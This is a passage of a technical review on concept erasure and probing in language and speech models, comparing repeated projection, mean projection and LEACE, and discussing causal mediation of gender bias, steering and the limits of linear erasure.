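Removing so many directions also removes information unrelated to the label. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, therefore replaced the projection step with two methods that need only one pass.

For each class, mean projection takes the difference between the class's average vector and the average of all the other classes. It then projects out these differences. The 12 broad tags give 12 directions.

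LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a method by Belrose and colleagues. It rests on a theorem: if all classes have the same average vector, no linear probe trained in the usual way can do better than one that ignores the vector. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, give the formula as

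$$x' = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix $W$ rescales the centred vector so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. $P$ keeps only the part that lies along the directions in which the class averages differ. $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector. It needs no training rounds, only averages and covariances.

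With two classes, it simplifies to

$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Both LEACE and mean projection move a vector only along $\delta$, and they differ in how far they move it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues describe mean projection as heuristic, but it also makes the class averages equal, so the same theorem should apply to it. LEACE's advantage is the smaller change to the vectors.

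### Part of speech at the last layer

Elazar and colleagues first erased information about the labels from BERT-base's last layer, with every word visible. Predicting visible words is easy, and BERT got 94% of them right without erasure. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Label | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction, label erased | Word prediction, random directions erased |
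|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing part of speech hurt word prediction far more than erasing random directions. The start of a phrase was also easy to read, but erasing it made word prediction very slightly better, so BERT doesn't seem to rely on it at this point. The pattern was similar with masked words, where erasing the 12 tags lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%.

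When words were masked, the erasure mostly hurt BERT's predictions of function words. Accuracy dropped from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it.

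Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't indicate how much a model uses a label. Across six labels, they found a rank correlation close to zero ($p = 0.87$) between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the label. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Named entities have the highest raw accuracy, but guessing alone scores 86% on them. Subtracting the score from guessing raises the rank correlation to 0.77. Labels with more directions removed also had more damage, without exception. With only six labels and such different amounts of erasure, the comparison can't settle whether probe accuracy indicates use. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, since it shows directly that a probe can read a label the model doesn't need for its prediction.

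### The 2025 correction

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech tests and compared the three erasers. The table shows word-prediction accuracy for visible words, in percent.

| Eraser | 45 tags erased | Random control | 12 tags erased | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection, 2020 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Repeated projection, 2025 rerun | 14.6 | 4.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
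| Mean projection | 65.4 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 71.0 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With the newer methods, erasing the 12 tags lowers word-prediction accuracy by only 4 to 7 points instead of 32, so most of the damage in the original experiment probably came from removing more than the tags. But the main finding remains, because erasing part of speech still hurts word prediction and erasing random directions hardly does. Giving the labels back restored accuracy more fully after mean projection or LEACE than after repeated projection.

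In the rerun of repeated projection, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the 45 tags, so the test appears to have failed. This is probably because of how the control counts directions. The rerun removed 765 directions, and 765 random directions take up almost all of a 768-dimensional space. The directions from repeated projection overlap much more. In the same experiment with masked words, removing 900 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 440. The random control therefore removed much more of the vector than erasing the tags did.

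For the newer methods, the control may instead be too weak. With masked words, erasing the 45 tags by mean projection left the vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.97 after erasing the same number of random directions. Mean projection changes the vectors more, which alone could cause some of the extra damage. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) uses a stricter control for erasing negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT-base. It matches random erasures by energy, or how much of the vector they remove, which seems fairer than matching the number of directions.

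### Part of speech layer by layer

To test the lower layers, Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags at one layer and trained new probes on every later layer. The results form a grid, with the layer of the erasure on one axis and the layer of the probe on the other.

For visible words, BERT largely restored the tags after an erasure in the first seven layers, and probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. After an erasure in the upper layers, they scored 17 to 46 points below normal. This makes sense because the vector still contains much of the word's identity after an erasure. Later layers can work out the tag again from that, but an erasure near the top leaves few layers to do so.

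Masked words showed the opposite pattern. After an erasure at layer 2, probes on the later layers scored only 33% to 42%, compared with 32% for guessing. The input at a masked position doesn't identify the word, so the later layers may depend on the little context that has reached that position by layer 2. The erasure may also have destroyed other information they needed. Elazar and colleagues report no random control for this grid.

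They also measured how well BERT predicted words after erasing the tag information at each layer, and subtracted the damage caused by erasing random directions. The remaining effect was largest at layer 11 for visible words, at 41 points, and around layer 3 and again at layer 12 for masked words.

Neither result matches the pattern of the probe's accuracy, which is high at every layer for visible words but only towards the last layers for masked ones. Elazar and colleagues contrast the result for visible words with the claim that BERT handles part of speech early. But that claim concerns where the tags become easier to read, which can happen long before the layer where losing them does the most harm.

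The damage from an erasure depends on whether later layers use the label and whether they can restore it. Small damage at layer 4 therefore doesn't mean that BERT ignores part of speech there. The number of directions removed also varied between layers, which makes the curves harder to compare. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the layer-by-layer tests, so these curves still depend on repeated projection. The tests need rerunning with LEACE or mean projection before anyone relies on the curves.

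### Following grammatical number from noun to verb

Word prediction in general depends on many things besides part of speech. Lasri and colleagues chose a narrower task that BERT can't solve without the subject's grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", BERT has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go", so the information that "boy" is singular must reach the masked position.

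They erased grammatical number with repeated projection. Erasing it at the subject noun had an effect only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the masked verb had an effect only after layer 9. They conclude that the information moves from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, but concede that the erasures alone can't identify the exact layers.

They also blocked attention to see how the information moves from the noun to the verb. Blocking it in any single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped the verb position from attending to the noun in layers 6 to 10, accuracy fell by about 10%. When they stopped every token from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by up to 40%, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8. So most of the information reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

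As a control, Lasri and colleagues also applied the eraser fitted on verbs to the noun and the one fitted on nouns to the masked verb. Neither did any harm, so removing directions that encode number for other words isn't enough to cause the damage.

A probe for nouns and verbs together was nearly perfect, but an eraser fitted on the same mixed set affected only the noun and had little effect at the masked verb. A probe can evidently succeed using directions that the model doesn't rely on for its prediction. For an erasure test, it is safer to fit the eraser on the same kind of word, in the same masked or visible state, as the word it will change.

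### Gender bias in GPT-2

An alternative to erasure is to replace parts of a model's computation with values from a different sentence. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, working mainly with GPT-2, a left-to-right text generator. They measured bias as a ratio of probabilities. After "The nurse said that", for example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1.

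To test one part of the model, they left "nurse" in the text but gave that part the value it would have had with "man". The indirect effect is the resulting relative change in the ratio $y$:

$$\frac{y_{\text{nurse, part from man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

In the 12-layer GPT-2, changing individual numbers in the occupation word's vector had the strongest effects in the word embeddings and the first layer. Changing 4% of these numbers matched the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of that 4% came from layers 0 and 1.

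To study attention, Vig and colleagues compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming" after prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The effects were concentrated in the middle layers. Ten of the 144 attention heads together had the same effect as all 144, and the six that contributed most were in layers 4 and 5.

Gender bias therefore appears in two places in GPT-2, the embeddings and the middle layers. This is plausible, because the stereotype attached to "nurse" belongs to the word itself, whereas working out whom "she" refers to requires attention between words. Saying only that the bias is in the middle layers would leave out the stronger effects in the embeddings.

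The results for BERT are less clear. In BERT-large, a few attention heads stood out under one way of scoring the continuations but not under another. BERT isn't built to continue a text, so there is no one obvious way to score a phrase of several words. The effects of the numbers in the occupation word's vector tended to fade gradually with depth in BERT and most of the other models.

That seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that editing layers 7 to 10 of BERT-base changes its choice of pronoun most. But they edited the vectors of all tokens, while Vig and colleagues changed only the occupation word. Once attention has passed the stereotype to other positions, changing the occupation word has less effect, just as erasing a noun's grammatical number stops mattering after layer 8.

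### Similar probe scores, different results after erasure

Krishnan and colleagues compared probing with erasure for speaker gender in two speech-recognition models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which turn audio into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch of sound. Starting at the lowest layer, they used LEACE to erase gender from each layer's input in turn, then trained a probe on that layer's output to see whether gender had come back.

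Probes read gender about equally well from layers 10 and 21 of the unchanged Wav2Vec2, so a probe profile would not have shown how differently the two layers behaved after erasure. The early layers restored gender almost completely, recovery weakened in the later ones, and the last two layers couldn't restore it at all.

The probes had averaged over the whole recording, which hid where in the recording the information was. Krishnan and colleagues probed ten separate points in each recording and found gender at nearly every point in the lower layers. In the last four layers, they could read it only at the beginning and end, and in the final layer those two points encoded it along shared directions. Gender information is easier to remove permanently when it is in so few places.

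They conclude that erasing gender has little effect on speech recognition. Wav2Vec2's share of wrong words rose only from 2.76% to 2.77% on one collection of recordings and from 23.96% to 24.18% on another. HuBERT's rose more, from 2.07% to 2.90% and from 19.23% to 21.57%. The first of those increases is about 40% more errors, which is hard to call small. But without a random control, we can't tell whether HuBERT uses gender or whether any edit at every layer would cause similar errors.

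### Steering

Researchers can also add a label instead of erasing it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* calculates the average vector of words in one grammatical form, such as the past tense, and subtracts it from the average for another, such as the "-ing" form. Adding a multiple of this difference to the vector for "jumped" should make it resemble the vector for "jumping". This method, called steering, works well in most of the models.

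Steering is less effective in middle layers that concentrate most of their variation in very few dimensions, although probes still identify the form accurately there. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia show this sharp compression, while BERT compresses its vectors gradually. The compressed layers also contain a few extremely large values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model.

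The study judges success by whether the layer's own linear probe changes its answer and doesn't check whether the model goes on to predict different words, so the result is limited evidence about whether the model uses the information. The weak effect is also puzzling, because adding the full difference between two averages should shift a linear probe's scores by the average gap between the two forms, which should be substantial if the probe is accurate. The extreme values may have distorted the averages or the probe. Until someone measures the effect on the models' predictions, the finding shows only that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that a simple edit will work.

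### Correlated features

Erasing a label also partly erases other features that correlate with it. Determiners, for example, are short and very common, so making their average vector equal to that of all other words also removes part of whatever encodes frequency. The damage might then come from losing frequency instead of part of speech.

Giving the label back is only a partial check. If accuracy recovers, the label is enough to make up for what BERT lost, but Elazar and colleagues point out that the eraser may still have removed unrelated features. A more direct check is to test the model on tasks that shouldn't depend on the label. Billa ran 11 such checks after erasing concepts from BERT-base, and 8 came out as expected. Elazar and colleagues also tried erasing a single distinction at a time. Erasing the distinction between determiners and all other words lowered accuracy on masked words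 from 57.0% to 51.0%. Erasing the one between nouns and all other words lowered it only to 55.8%, close to the 56.1% to 56.5% for random directions.

### Traces that linear erasure misses

These erasers guarantee at most that a *linear* probe will fail. BERT's later layers aren't linear, so they may still be able to use the information that remains. Krishnan and colleagues found that a non-linear probe could still detect gender after LEACE, especially in the early layers, which also restored it best.

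*Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) shows how much a linear probe can miss. The study labelled words from BERT-base that aren't explicitly gendered, such as "engineer" and "lipstick", as male or female according to where their vectors fell along a gender direction. It then removed gender with RLACE, another linear eraser, and the probe's accuracy dropped from 99.95% to 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing.

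Two measures that involve no trained classifier, called indicator tasks in the study, hardly changed. One compares how strongly the words are associated with career and family. Its score fell from 1.17 to 1.13, where anything above 0.8 counts as high. The other is the correlation between a word's original gender bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours, which fell from 0.64 to 0.60.

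The study concludes that bias remains in a form that linear probes can't detect. That is probably partly true, but the neighbours may also reflect topic. "Lipstick" and "skirts" would be close together even in a model that encoded no gender information, because both relate to appearance. Neither measure shows whether BERT uses the remaining information.

Finding no damage after linear erasure is therefore weaker evidence than finding damage that clearly exceeds a well-matched control. Before concluding that a model doesn't use a label, a researcher should train a non-linear probe on the erased vectors and probe the later layers to see whether the label reappears. If it does, erasing it again at every later layer, as Krishnan and colleagues did, tests whether the model's performance depends on it.
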